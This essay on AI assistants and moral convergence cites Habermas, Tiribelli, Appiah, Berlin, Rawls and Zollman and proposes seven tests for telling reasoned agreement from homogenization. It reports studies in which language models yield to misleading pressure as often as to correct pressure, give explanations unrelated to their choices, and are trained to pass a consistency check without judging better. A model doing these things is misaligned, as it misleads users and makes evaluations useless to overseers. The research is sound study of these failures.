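Tailoring an argument to its listener can be legitimate. A good doctor explains the same diagnosis differently to a nurse and to a frightened child. People who agree for different reasons may be in a stronger position than people who share one reason, because a flaw in one argument doesn't undermine the others. Tailoring becomes a problem if the persuader settled on the conclusion beforehand, because it would then drop important considerations that failed to move a listener and repeat minor ones that worked.

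The philosopher Jürgen Habermas built his theory of discourse ethics around a similar contrast. In "communicative action", people use language to reach a shared understanding and are open to one another's reasons. In "strategic action", they choose whatever means serve an end they already have. Monti (2026), in *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models*, uses this theory to argue that chatbots take no part in the search for mutual understanding.

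1. People who try to reach an understanding implicitly claim that what they say is true, that it is right by shared norms, and that they mean it.
2. They can back up these claims because they live in the world, belong to a society and have an inner life.
3. A language model has none of these, so it can produce such claims but cannot stand behind them.
4. A language model also cannot question the rules that it operates under. If its developer bans a word, it cannot contest the ban.
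5. Therefore, a user who revises her values in conversation with a chatbot is really doing so alone, and the developer can influence the result from outside the conversation.

The third premise is the most disputed. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) describes a split between philosophers who think a sufficiently complex AI system could be a moral agent and those who think current systems can only act in accordance with reasons, not for them. *Artificial Persons* (2026) cites several philosophers closer to the first view, including Semler, who argues that AI systems may have moral understanding and respond to moral reasons.

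Even if Monti is right about the third premise, people may still be able to converge through reasons with a chatbot's help. Sonja can learn that it is raining by looking out of the window, even though the window isn't communicating with her. Monti's point about outside influence seems more important, and it does not depend on what language models are. A chatbot that understood and meant what it said would still lead its users astray if its developer had chosen its values badly.

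There is also evidence that the reasons a model gives do not always match its choices. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) sorted language models' explanations of moral dilemmas by the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral reasoning. Nearly all the models overwhelmingly gave explanations from the two highest stages, which appeal to general principles, while people's answers mostly belong to the fourth, which appeals to law and social order. Some models gave these higher-stage explanations for choices typical of a lower stage. If an assistant's explanation has little to do with its recommendation, a user could refute the explanation without changing the recommendation.

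### Losing the habit of moral reasoning

Someone who meets a biased selector can protect herself by asking what it left out. Simona Tiribelli (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Moral Progress*, argues that AI may weaken people's ability to do this. She is concerned with what Buchanan and Powell call open-ended moral reasoning, in which people examine the moral rules and concepts they live by and sometimes revise or abandon them. On their theory, it becomes widespread only under certain conditions:

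- People have the technology to spread ideas widely.
- They can speak and associate freely, and no one party controls the means of communication.
- Many of them know that other societies do things differently.
- They expect one another to give real reasons, not just to appeal to authority or tradition.

Tiribelli argues that AI systems undermine the last two. The algorithms behind search engines, social networks and chatbots sort people into groups with similar views and show them whatever best serves the provider's goals, such as more clicks on advertisements. People then meet fewer unfamiliar ideas and have to justify themselves less often. With less practice, they gradually lose the ability to judge whether the moral rules they follow need revising.

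She offers no measurements of this loss, and most of the research she draws on concerns echo chambers on social media. If she is right, people would probably split into several hostile groups whose members agree with one another, so they could lose the habit of moral reasoning without all converging on one view. But if a persuader that tailored its arguments then brought all the groups to the same verdict, few of their members could tell whether it was a good one.

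Tiribelli defines moral progress narrowly, in a way close to Buchanan and Powell's robust sense. On her definition, a change counts as progress only if it substantially depends on many people using their moral capacities. This explains why the loss of moral reasoning worries her so much, but the definition fits some famous reforms badly.

### Duelling and footbinding

The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah examined several such reforms in *The Honor Code* (2010). In 1829 the Duke of Wellington, then Britain's prime minister, fought a duel with the Earl of Winchilsea. According to *The Honour Code*, The Independent's review of the book, such a duel would have been inconceivable less than three decades later. New arguments did not cause the change, since the church had long considered duelling immoral, Enlightenment philosophers had thought it irrational, and states across Europe had made it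 a crime.

In China, families bound young girls' feet to keep them small, which crippled many for life but made them more marriageable. Here too, as Kirkus Reviews' *The Honor Code* reports, the arguments against the practice were well known long before it ended. Appiah thinks ideas about honour changed in both cases. Duelling had once shown that a gentleman deserved respect, but later it only made him look foolish. Footbinding, by contrast, damaged the reputation of the whole country. According to another review, Garner's (2010) *What Drives Social Progress?*, Appiah thinks nations want other people's esteem just as individuals do. The reformer Kang Youwei told the emperor in 1898 that footbinding made China an object of ridicule abroad.

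Appiah's explanation is contested. The reviewer for The New York Review of Books described it to four knowledgeable friends, who were highly sceptical. The end of footbinding was plainly an improvement, since it spared millions of girls, and on the outcome account that is enough to count as progress. But if Appiah's explanation is correct, the change looks much less impressive on the history account, because people already had the reasons and had not acted on them.

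On the counterfactual account, shame looks like a cause of homogenization. Honour kept duelling and footbinding going for generations before it helped to end them, and some families still kill daughters in its name. In an interview for Times Higher Education's *Unshackling a great notion*, Appiah acknowledges that honour has an undemocratic and hierarchical side. He wants to make it more democratic and use it to get people to do the right thing.

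The campaign against footbinding was more responsive to reasons than this suggests, because reformers chose what to be ashamed of and would have had a much weaker case if bound feet had been painless. But foreigners also mocked harmless Chinese customs, so their ridicule was a poor guide to which customs were wrong.

Social pressure can also help people act on reasons they already accept. A father might think footbinding cruel and still bind his daughter's feet, because otherwise nobody would marry her. Chinese reformers founded societies whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. A father who joined could act on his existing objection to footbinding, because his daughter was now more likely to find a husband without it. We don't know how many fathers were in this position, but the reasons they already accepted did eventually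 change their behaviour.

Shame can therefore bring about moral progress, and so can a feedback loop that happens to run in the right direction. Anyone who counts the end of footbinding as progress must reject either Tiribelli's narrow definition or the claim that shame was the main cause.

### What the counterfactual account costs

Of the three accounts, the counterfactual one handles these cases best. Unlike the outcome account, it lets people distinguish history A from history B before they know the right answer about meat. Unlike the history account, it counts the biased selector as a problem and allows for good advice that people take on trust. But it needs revision and has several drawbacks.

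The repair deals with causes that never take effect. Suppose the people in history A weigh the arguments and conclude that buying the meat is wrong. A company that wants this result was ready to flood them with propaganda if they had leaned the other way, so they would have reached the same view even if the reasons had pointed elsewhere. But the company did not intervene, and their reasoning was sound. So we should ask how the process that actually changed their minds would have responded to different reasons, and ignore any process that played no part. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used similar stories in 1969 to argue that people can be responsible for acts they could not have avoided.

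One problem with the account is that it permits too much. Suppose a wise ruler studies a moral question honestly and then forces everybody to accept his answer. The resulting agreement would satisfy the account, because his answer would have been different if the reasons had been different. Anyone who objects has to appeal to something else, such as people's freedom or the value of understanding. So does anyone who regrets that the users of a perfectly reliable assistant understand nothing.

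Another drawback is that people have to agree on which considerations are relevant. That is easier than agreeing on the answer, but it still requires a moral judgement. Somebody who thinks that hens' suffering doesn't matter will not be impressed that a town's opinion depends on it.

On this account, good convergence and homogenization also differ by degree. At one extreme, a cause works equally well for either view. If 70 of the towns with cruel farms and 40 of the towns with decent farms came to think buying the meat was wrong, their people would be responding to how the hens are treated, but only weakly. Any cutoff for calling this homogenization would be partly arbitrary.

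The last drawback is a practical one, which is that a real population has only one history, so nobody can observe what it would have concluded if its farms had been different.

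## Tests that tell the two kinds of convergence apart

Researchers can observe only one history of a population, but they can use small experiments to approximate others. They can give similar people opposite advice, change the order of the arguments, or keep a verdict and remove the reasons for it. Suppose the poll about factory-farmed meat has moved from 30% to 90% and nobody knows why. Seven tests could help show whether people responded to reasons. Some examine the people who changed their minds, and others examine the assistant that advised them, because people who defer to an assistant respond to reasons only if the assistant does.

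### One source, opposite views

In the symmetry test, researchers randomly assign people to one of two versions of the same source, which argue for opposite sides, and compare how far each group moves towards the side its version supports. Equal movement points to homogenization, because the source's leaning decides the result. If one group moves much further, something other than the source's leaning matters, and that may be the strength of the reasons.

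*Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment of this kind with 124 people. The researchers instructed one copy of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to argue from moral rules, and another to argue from consequences. Participants first judged 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed each dilemma with one of the two chatbots, for about two and a half exchanges on average, and judged it again. Two weeks later, they judged all 20 alone again.

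The dilemmas were designed to measure concern for rules and concern for consequences separately, so a participant can score high on both. In ten of them, a harmful act has the better overall result, as when killing one person saves several, so rules count against the act and consequences favor it. In the other ten, a similar act does too little good to justify the harm, so both count against it. A participant's consequence score is the share of harmful acts she rejects in the second group minus the share she rejects in the first. Her rule score is the share she rejects in the first group divided by one minus her consequence score. If she rejects nine of the ten acts in the second group and four of the ten in the first, her consequence score is 0.5 and her rule score is 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 0.8.

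The table gives the average scores on a scale where 0 is the average of all the measurements and 1 is one standard deviation above it.

| Chatbot | Score | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argued from rules | Rules | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Argued from rules | Consequences | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.33 |
| Argued from consequences | Rules | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
| Argued from consequences | Consequences | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

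Right after the discussions, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations on rules and 0.98 on consequences. A gap of 0.90 means a random member of the rule group would have a higher rule score than a random member of the other group about 74% of the time. Two weeks later, the gaps were still 0.53 and 0.73.

In a follow-up experiment with 274 Americans, Lyu and colleagues added a control group that used no chatbot and asked everyone about 11 policies, including abortion rights, gun restrictions, the death penalty and the use of torture on terrorists. Neither chatbot had tried to persuade anyone about policy. In the group that talked to the rule-based chatbot, the rise in rule scores was associated with lower support for ten of the policies and less willingness to vote for each of the 11, by roughly 0.2 to 0.5 points on a seven-point scale. The other chatbot's effect on consequence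 scores made no significant difference to views on any policy. The policies do not all belong to one political side, and Lyu and colleagues think a rule-based outlook makes people wary of approving any change that might do wrong. Their estimates cover only the chatbot's influence through rule scores, so they do not show how much overall support differed between the groups.

An instruction from the experimenters decided which way people moved, which looks like homogenization but isn't decisive. Rules and consequences both bear on these dilemmas, and someone who hears a real but partial reason can come to care more about consequences without caring any less about rules. We would then expect the pattern in the experiment with 124 people, where each chatbot raised one inclination and left the other roughly unchanged. The follow-up fits this reading less well, because the group that talked to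 the rule-based chatbot also had much lower consequence scores than the control group (−0.59 against 0.01). A further limitation is that no participant talked to both chatbots. Some people may be open only to arguments about rules and others only to arguments about consequences, in which case the averages would move in both directions even though each person could be moved in only one.

Unequal shifts in opinion can also mislead. Landes and colleagues, who ran experiments on deference to AI advice, asked 490 people about everyday dilemmas, such as whether to keep a promise to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 after finding a buyer who would pay $300. On a 100-point scale, selfish advice changed answers by an average of 22 points and unselfish advice by 15. This doesn't show that the selfish reasons were better, because people may have started closer to the unselfish end. In a later sample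 given the same dilemmas, the average starting answer was 25 on a scale from −50 (selfish) to 50 (unselfish), which left three times as much room to move towards selfishness.

Wolff (2026), in *What Should (A)I Do?*, found a different imbalance. In nine life-and-death dilemmas, advice to follow a moral rule reliably changed people's choices, but advice to do whatever had the best consequences hardly did. The arguments for the rules may have been better, or most participants may already have disliked killing. Researchers can reduce this problem by choosing questions on which people start near the middle, but they cannot remove every prior leaning.

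### Hearing both sides in either order

If two chatbots each offer real but partial reasons, someone who talks to both should reach the same view whichever she talks to first. An order test would check this by giving half of the participants the case against buying factory-farmed meat first and the other half the case for it first.

The order of the arguments should not matter, because reasons combine like numbers in a multiplication. Suppose a man thinks buying the meat is as likely to be wrong as not, odds of 1 to 1. A description of the cages multiplies his odds by four, and figures on poor households' food bills halve them. He ends with odds of 2 to 1, or 67%, in either order. If 67% of each half of a group end up thinking that buying the meat is wrong, they have responded consistently to the two cases. If the figures are 80% for those who heard the case against meat last and 50% for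 those who heard it first, the order made a difference of 30 percentage points.

The order test is also fairer to participants, because everyone hears both sides. In a symmetry test, some people hear only one side, and the results of Lyu and colleagues suggest that the effect can last for weeks.

People who ignore both cases will also end up with the same view whichever they hear first, so researchers have to check that each case changes people's views when they hear it alone. An assistant that favors one side might write a strong case for it and a weak one for the other, which would bring everybody to its view in either order. To prevent that, people who sincerely hold each view should write the case for it, or at least approve it. Order can also matter for innocent reasons, such as people forgetting part of what they heard earlier.

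Wolff ran a related experiment in which participants received advice from a human and an AI system at the same time. When the two disagreed, people responded to what the advice said and how helpful it seemed, not to which adviser gave it. That is mildly encouraging, but because the advice arrived together, the experiment does not show whether order matters.

Researchers have tested AI models with a simpler version of the order test, swapping the order of the possible answers. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) showed in *Consistency Is Not Validity* how a model can learn to pass this test without judging any better. They trained a small version of Google's Gemma 4 to argue about 156 dilemmas from classic novels, and rewarded the arguments that the model itself rated highest. Swapping the answers reversed the model's verdict on 14.3% of ambiguous moral questions before training and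 6.6% after.

The model's judgement did not improve to match. When the researchers told it about a conflict from each person's side in turn, it agreed with both narrators 45.3% of the time before training and 44.0% afterwards. Its accuracy at matching fables to their morals fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. Putting four worked examples in the prompt also cut reversals to 2.1%, without any training. If developers optimised their assistants to pass an order test, passing it would no longer be much evidence of good judgement.

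### Giving way to good and bad pressure

When people tell an assistant that it is wrong, they are sometimes right. A direction test measures whether the assistant changes its answer more often when the change is an improvement. If it gives way equally often to helpful and misleading pressure, its change of mind is not evidence of which view is better.

Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, gave nine language models factual and moral questions with two possible answers, one of which counted as correct. They then added a line claiming, without reasons, that experts or most people favoured one of the answers, sometimes the correct one and sometimes the other. They collected 972,000 responses across all the variations.

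On factual questions, the models corrected 40.2% of their wrong answers under helpful pressure and abandoned 31.8% of their right answers under misleading pressure. On moral questions, they corrected 36.8% and abandoned 37.1%. Kim and Flanigan divided the rate of good changes by the rate of bad changes for each model and averaged the results, which gave 1.58 for factual questions and 1.04 for moral ones. A ratio of 1 means a model yields to misleading pressure as often as to helpful pressure.

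Kim and Flanigan also tried two instructions that might have helped.

| Instruction to the models (moral questions) | Good changes | Bad changes | Average ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.8% | 37.1% | 1.04 |
| Reason briefly before answering | 51.0% | 50.7% | 1.01 |
| Judge independently of what others think | 17.2% | 16.3% | 1.18 |

Reasoning made the models yield more often in both directions, and the instruction to be independent made them yield less often in both. The researchers also read 500 explanations that models gave after yielding to misleading pressure. On factual questions, about 35% of these explanations reached the right answer before the model gave the wrong one. On moral questions only 16% did, and in most of the rest the pressure had already distorted the reasoning.

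These results are less damning than they look. Before any pressure, the models were right on 50.3% of the moral questions, and guessing between two options gives 50%. A model that matches the official answers no more often than chance shows no sign of knowing which answer is official, so we should expect it to follow pressure towards and away from that answer equally often. The ratio of 1.04 may therefore add little to the accuracy score.

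The low accuracy is puzzling because the moral questions came from ETHICS, the same collection on which Machidon and colleagues found that the strongest models usually matched the majority human verdict. The way Kim and Flanigan presented or scored the questions may explain part of the difference. Their nine models were also old, all dating from 2024 or the first half of 2025, and the averages combine very different results. On factual questions, GPT-4o was over three times as likely to make a good change as a bad one, while three smaller models made bad changes slightly more often than good ones.

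Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, tested newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen-3.7-Max, on 78 moral dilemmas. Because the dilemmas have no agreed answers, Wang and Koch could not classify changes in the models' positions as good or bad, so they studied what else the changes depended on. After reading an argument for a position close to their own on a seven-point scale, models moved 30% to 50% of the way towards it. When the position was at least four points away, they moved only 7% to 24% of the way, and differences in argument quality did not explain the gap.

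Models also gave more weight to a view when the researchers presented it as the model's own earlier judgement. In another experiment, a model discussed a dilemma with three other AI agents. The more capable models kept their positions against a majority but gave in when all three agents disagreed with them. The agents were all copies of one model, and the researchers had assigned their positions, so their agreement was no evidence that they were right.

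How often a model changes its mind is less informative. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) had pairs of models debate moral dilemmas and safety questions for ten rounds. GPT-5 changed its stated position in 54.7% of cases, DeepSeek V3.1 in 44.4% and Claude Sonnet 4 in 24.9%. Models also changed position when nobody was trying to persuade them, as when Grok 4 switched sides on 27.2% of political questions after reading long political texts. A model should change its position when it is given a good argument, so GPT-5 could be more open-minded than Claude or merely easier to sway.

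GPT-5 changed its position 72.7% of the time when another model tried to persuade it with information, and 64.4% of the time when the other model appealed to the opinions of prominent people. Information was therefore only slightly more persuasive, though some of it may have been poor.

A direction test requires a known correct answer, and nobody has one for whether buying factory-farmed meat is wrong. Researchers could instead challenge an assistant on relevant facts, such as whether a caged hen can spread her wings, using both true and false corrections. If it accepts the false ones as readily as the true ones, its answers don't depend on how farms actually treat hens, and we shouldn't expect its moral advice to either.

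### Changes of mind that people could have predicted

A rational person cannot expect evidence she hasn't seen to make her more confident on average. If she could, she should be more confident already. Mathematicians call this the martingale property.

Suppose a woman is 60% confident that the hens on a local farm suffer, and an inspector is about to report on them. The inspector has an 80% chance of reporting suffering if the hens suffer, and a 20% chance if they don't. The chance of a report of suffering is therefore 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 56%, and that report would raise her confidence to about 86%. There is a 44% chance that the inspector will report no suffering, which would lower her confidence to about 27%. The average of the two outcomes, weighted by their chances, is exactly 60%, her current confidence. She can foresee that her confidence is slightly more likely to rise than to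 fall, but a fall would be larger.

People can use this property to check themselves. If the woman expects that a month of conversations with her assistant will leave her 80% confident, then either she already has good grounds for 80% and should adopt that confidence now, or she expects the assistant to move her by something other than evidence and should be wary of the conversations.

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned the property into a test for AI models. Two of the researchers, Tianyi Qiu and Zhonghao He, also worked on the mathematical model of lock-in. They asked models to reason about many questions and used another model to estimate, from 0 to 1, how strongly each one believed an answer at the beginning and at the end. They then fitted a straight line:

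change in belief = β₁ × starting belief + β₀

The slope, β₁, is the Martingale Score, which should be about zero for a rational reasoner. If β₁ is 0.1 and the intercept, β₀, is −0.05, a model that starts at 0.9 tends to rise to 0.94, and one that starts at 0.1 tends to fall to 0.06. Both become more confident in their initial view, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment.

They tested models from several companies on forecasts of real events, decisions about academic papers, and moral and political opinions from the r/ChangeMyView forum. Entrenchment was widespread in all three, whether a model reasoned alone or debated a copy of itself. On forecasts, where the right answer eventually became known, more entrenched reasoning was less accurate. Nobody can check whether the same is true of the moral opinions, but the forecast result is a reason to take the score seriously there. *From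 Drift to Coherence* (2026) uses the same property to measure whether a language model's belief drifts as it generates a series of answers to one question.

Researchers could apply the same test to people who use an assistant. In a feedback loop where old opinions count as new evidence, people grow surer of what they already thought, so their starting views predict how they will change.

The test has several weaknesses:

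- Someone who never changes her mind passes it perfectly, because her changes are always zero.
- Errors of measurement can hide entrenchment. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), which applies the test to AI agents, shows that random errors push the slope below zero even for a rational agent, because a belief that came out too high by accident will probably come out lower next time. If true beliefs vary with a standard deviation of 20 points and the measurements have a random error of 10, a rational group will appear to have a slope of −0.2. A group with a true slope of 0.1 will appear to have one of −0.12, so it will look open-minded.
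- The slope can miss a house view that pulls everybody the same way. If everyone ends up 90% confident, those who started lowest will have moved furthest, and the slope will be negative. Researchers therefore need to look at the average change as well.
- A large average change on one question proves little. If an inspector reports cruelty on every farm in the country, a whole population may rightly become more confident at once. The martingale property describes what happens on average over many pieces of evidence, so researchers need many questions, on some of which the evidence will turn out each way.

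### Groups that do not influence one another

Researchers could divide people into groups that use separately trained assistants and do not talk to one another, then compare the views the groups reach. If reasons lead people to a view, the groups should tend to reach it independently, whereas a feedback loop should lead them to different views, depending on where each group started.

In 2006, Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts ran a similar test with music. More than 14,000 people listened to unknown songs on a website and could download the ones they liked. Most were assigned to one of eight separate "worlds", where they could see how often others in the same world had downloaded each song. The rest could not see download counts, and their choices were used to measure the songs' quality. Hits in one world were often not hits in another, although the best songs rarely did badly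 and the worst rarely did well. Comparing the worlds showed that quality explained part of a song's success and the influence of other listeners explained much of the rest.

Suppose ten groups each came to agree that buying factory-farmed meat was wrong. If each group had been equally likely to settle on either answer, the chance of all ten agreeing would be 1 in 512. But if every group began with a small majority against factory farming, a feedback loop could produce the same agreement by amplifying that majority in each group. The researchers should start some groups with 30% against buying the meat and others with 70%. If the groups still reach the same answer, a loop that only amplified the starting majority could not explain it.

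Real groups are hard to keep separate because their assistants may share one mistake and pass it on to every group. Groups that reason equally well might also reach different conclusions if farms in their countries treat hens differently, or if poor households in some countries depend more on cheap eggs.

### Keeping the verdict and removing the reasons

A new-reasons test measures whether people are persuaded by the reasons a source gives or by the fact that it has taken a side. Researchers give everyone the same recommendation but vary the reasons for it. If people respond to reasons, the recommendation should persuade them more when it comes with good reasons than when it comes with none.

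Landes and colleagues used this design and found that good reasons persuaded people no more than no reasons. Their 663 participants faced the laptop dilemma or a similar one, and the AI adviser always recommended the selfish choice. The sensible reasons included what the extra $100 could buy, while the absurd ones included that laptops are known to become sentient and might feel underappreciated if sold too cheaply. The recommendation without reasons moved people about 7 points towards the selfish answer on the 100-point scale, and the absurd reasons moved them about 7 points the other way. Landes and colleagues suggest that people accept advice if it seems good enough, without weighing the reasons. They cite an independent study by Krügel and colleagues, which also found that justifications made advice no more persuasive in a life-and-death dilemma.

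Asking people why they changed their minds would not work as well, because in the experiment with 490 people, their opinion of the adviser did not predict its influence on them. Half of them first used a version that gave useless advice. It told someone whose teammates were not doing their share of the work to hold daily interpretive dance sessions and buy potted plants. People rated this version far below the sensible one, but they followed its later advice about the dilemmas just as much.

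Still, the laptop experiment may underestimate how much people respond to reasons. Everybody knows that $100 is useful and that breaking a promise hurts people, so the sensible reasons added little that participants couldn't have thought of themselves. The test is most informative when the reasons are new to participants. Half of a group could read an AI adviser's judgment that buying the meat is wrong, while the other half read the same judgment along with an unpublished inspection report on local farms. If the report made no difference, people would be deferring to the AI.

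Passing this test doesn't show that people heard a fair selection of reasons, because they would probably respond just as well to an accurate account of the cages alone.

### Stating the view they gave up

If people changed their minds by weighing both sides, they should be able to give a fair account of the view they rejected. In 2011, the economist Bryan Caplan proposed a way to check this, the ideological Turing test, named after Alan Turing's test of whether a machine could pass for a person in conversation. Ten people who have turned against factory-farmed meat and ten who still defend buying it could each write a short case for buying it. Other defenders would read all 20 without names and guess which ten came from real supporters. If they were right only about half the time, the converts would understand the view well enough to pass for people who hold it.

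People who have changed their minds may pass from memory, however. In the meat example, most of the people who now think buying the meat is wrong used to think the opposite, and they could repeat their old reasons even if a feedback loop had changed their minds. They should also explain why those reasons no longer convince them. The test would be harder for people who grew up after the change, because they have no old view to remember. Everyone would have to write without a chatbot, because it could produce a convincing case for someone who understood none of it.

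Failing the test doesn't prove homogenization either. Someone who visits a farm, sees hens in obvious distress and stops buying eggs has a good reason for her decision, even if she can't explain how farmers set prices.

### The tests in the meat example

The table shows what we should expect from each test if people weighed arguments and visited farms (history A), and if a feedback loop amplified a house view (history B).

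| Test | What researchers would do | If people weighed reasons (history A) | If a loop amplified a house view (history B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetry | Have the same source argue against the meat to some people and for it to others | People move further towards one side | People move about equally far either way |
| Order | Let everyone hear both cases, half in each order | Both halves move and end close together | The final view depends on which case came last |
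| Direction | Press people and their assistant with true and false claims about hens | They accept the true claims more often | They accept both about equally often |
| Prediction | Record people's confidence on many questions, including meat, over several months | Starting views do not predict the changes | People grow surer of what they already thought, or drift towards the assistant's answers |
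| Separate groups | Give ten groups separately trained assistants, and start some groups at 30% and others at 70% | Most groups reach the same answer | Each group moves further in the direction it started |
| New reasons | Give some people a bare verdict and others the verdict with a new farm inspection | The inspection makes a clear difference | The bare verdict works just as well |
| Fair statement | Ask converts to write the case for buying the meat | Defenders often mistake it for their own | Defenders can easily tell |

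People who simply defer to an assistant (history C) would look much like the people in history B on these tests. They would follow the assistant in either direction, accept a verdict given without reasons and struggle to state the other side. Tests of the assistant would show the difference. A reliable assistant would accept true corrections and reject false ones, and groups that relied on different reliable assistants would mostly agree. An assistant that always called the meat wrong could also bring every group to the same answer, but it would keep giving that answer when researchers showed it good evidence that the hens lived well.

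Nobody has run all these tests on one population. The experiments on people described here mostly used paid volunteers, who talked to a chatbot or read its advice once and had little at stake in their answers. A population that has used the same assistant for years may behave differently, and by then some of the tests will be hard to run. The prediction test needs records of what people thought before the change. The symmetry and order tests work best on people who have not yet made up their minds, and the separate-groups test needs groups that have not already shared a source. The fair-statement test needs judges who still hold the view that everybody else gave up, and the town of 1,000 has only 100 of them at 90% agreement and none at 100%.

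## How much moral disagreement is worth keeping

If everyone in a town agrees about factory-farmed meat and they are wrong, they are unlikely to find out. People who disagree might notice the mistake, but if the town is right, some of them will do harm by acting on their own mistake. Whether the disagreement is worth keeping depends partly on the moral question.

### Prohibitions and ways of life

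One approach is to seek agreement on basic prohibitions, such as those against murder and slavery, and accept disagreement about what makes a life good. Isaiah Berlin's pluralism supports this kind of division. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Berlin, he attacked "monism", the belief that every genuine question has exactly one true answer, that there is a dependable way to find it, and that all the true answers fit together. He thought that a spontaneous life leaves less room for dependability and that neither value always comes first, so people can reasonably build their lives around different values.

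Berlin denied that this made him a relativist, by which he meant someone who treats human sacrifice as a matter of taste, like preferring white coffee to black. He thought that people share some values because they share a human nature, and so can agree that slavery, ritual murder and the Nazi gas chambers are wrong. He also wrote that the "first public obligation is to avoid extremes of suffering".

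John Rawls, an American political philosopher, reached a similar division by asking how people with incompatible outlooks can live under one set of laws. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls* explains that he used the term "comprehensive doctrine" for someone's whole view of God, right and wrong, and how to live. Conscientious people will answer these questions differently because the questions are so difficult and people's experiences differ so much. Rawls called this variety of tolerant outlooks "reasonable pluralism". He thought that only oppression could unite a society around one comprehensive doctrine, even Mill's, but that citizens could still agree on some political ideas, such as that they are free and equal and should cooperate on fair terms.

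Rawls's view also gives a reason to distrust some kinds of agreement. According to Contemporary Thinkers' *John Rawls*, Rawls called the variety of reasonable doctrines the "inevitable long-term result" of human reason under free institutions. If he was right, and all the users of one AI assistant came to share one idea of the good life, free reasoning would probably not be the cause. His claim about oppression would then need correcting, because the assistant would have produced agreement without force.

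*Reasonable Pluralism and the Domain of the Political* objects that free reasoning divides people on most political questions too, and that they agree on only a few, highly abstract points. For example, citizens may all accept that they are equal but disagree about whether equality requires equally good schools. Agreement on a prohibition can have just as little content if people disagree about which acts it covers.

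### Which side factory farming falls on

The meat example is hard to classify. If a hen's suffering matters a great deal, buying the meat contributes to a serious wrong against a victim, and people should agree to stop. If it matters very little, buying the meat is just part of how some people live, and variety does no harm. So people would have to settle much of the dispute before they could classify the question.

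Neither Berlin nor Rawls settles the question of caged hens. Berlin's obligation to avoid extreme suffering would cover them if it applied to animals, but he gave priority to avoiding harm to human beings. Rawls suggested that his theory could extend to the treatment of animals, but did not show how. The political ideas he relied on concern citizens, a group that does not include hens.

Slavery once posed the same problem. A planter in 1780 could have defended it as his own way of running his estate, and many of his neighbours would have agreed. The division between prohibitions and ways of life works well for slavery now because people no longer doubt that slaves were victims. On questions that are still open, people need to ask how likely the prevailing view is to be wrong, how likely dissenters are to expose the mistake, and how much harm their dissent does.

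### Diversity until the evidence is in

The philosopher Kevin Zollman studied when a group of scientists benefits from disagreement. His main example was the cause of stomach ulcers. In 1954 a gastroenterologist named Palmer examined stomach tissue from more than 1,000 patients and found no bacteria, but he had used a stain that does not show the relevant bacterium well. Most researchers gave up the idea that bacteria cause ulcers and worked on stomach acid instead. A Greek doctor, John Lykoudis, treated ulcers with antibiotics, apparently with great success, but could not publish his results and was eventually fined. In 1979 Robin Warren saw the bacterium in a human stomach, and his colleague Barry Marshall later drank a solution of it and fell ill. By the time they had convinced other scientists, the field had lost about 30 years.

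Zollman pointed out that the researchers had behaved sensibly, since each followed the best evidence available. To show how sensible people can get stuck like this, he modelled scientists choosing between two methods as gamblers choosing between two slot machines. One method succeeds 50% of the time and the other 49.9%. In each round, every scientist tries the method she currently thinks better 1,000 times. She then updates her estimates from her own results and those of the colleagues she hears from. After 10,000 rounds, Zollman checked whether everybody had settled on the better method.

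In this model, people learn about a method only if someone uses it. Suppose one treatment cures 80% of patients and another 75%, but a doctor believes that the first cures only 25%. She will use the second, find that it works as well as she expected, and never discover that the first is better.

Zollman found that groups of scientists were least reliable when everyone saw all the results. If the better method happened to give poor results early on, everyone saw them and dropped it. Groups did best when the scientists formed a ring and each heard only from two neighbours, because some kept using the better method while others were discouraged.

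Stubbornness had a similar effect. A scientist whose starting estimate counts as much as 8 trials will move from 50% to 60% after seeing 8 successes in 12 trials, but one whose estimate counts as much as 100 trials will move only to 52%. When scientists were extremely stubborn, sharing all the results worked best, because they needed a lot of evidence to agree. When they were both stubborn and poorly informed, many groups never agreed. Zollman concluded that groups need "transient diversity", enough variety to stop them from dropping a good idea too soon, but not so much that they cannot settle on the best one.

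*Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that the same holds for group problem solving outside science. Critics have replied that poor communication helps only under some modelling conditions, and that cutting people off from information is bad advice for real groups. Wu and O'Connor (2023), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, also warn that methods of preserving diversity can do harm by delaying agreement on a successful theory.

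### What carries over to ethics

The basic mechanism carries over, because people learn little about a way of life that nobody tries. A population that consults one assistant resembles Zollman's fully connected group, since an early mistake can reach everybody at once. Early evidence similarly counts for too much in the lock-in model. Stubborn dissenters are most useful in such a population, because they keep trying what others have abandoned. Personalised assistants that flatter their users could make people both stubborn and poorly informed, the combination that left Zollman's groups divided.

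But feedback is usually weaker in ethics than in medicine. A doctor can see whether an ulcer heals, but nobody could settle whether Caribbean emancipation succeeded just by looking at its results. Conclusive evidence may therefore never arrive. Mill expected more questions to be settled as mankind improved, but Zollman's model gives no reason to expect this where results cannot settle them.

Feedback is strongest when the people affected can refuse or complain. In the town where 100 husbands think they may force their wives to have sex, the wives can say what that is like, but hens cannot tell anyone how their treatment feels. When feedback is weak, mistakes last longer, so it is more important to have people looking for them, but those people are also less likely to find any.

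### An illustrative calculation

Suppose a society agrees completely on a moral view and acts on it. It gains 10 units of well-being a year if the view is right and loses 10 a year if the view is wrong, and nobody ever discovers the mistake. If the society keeps some dissenters, its well-being is 1 unit a year lower. But if the majority is wrong, the dissenters have a 2% chance each year of exposing the mistake, after which everyone adopts the better view. These numbers are invented to illustrate how the considerations combine over 100 years.

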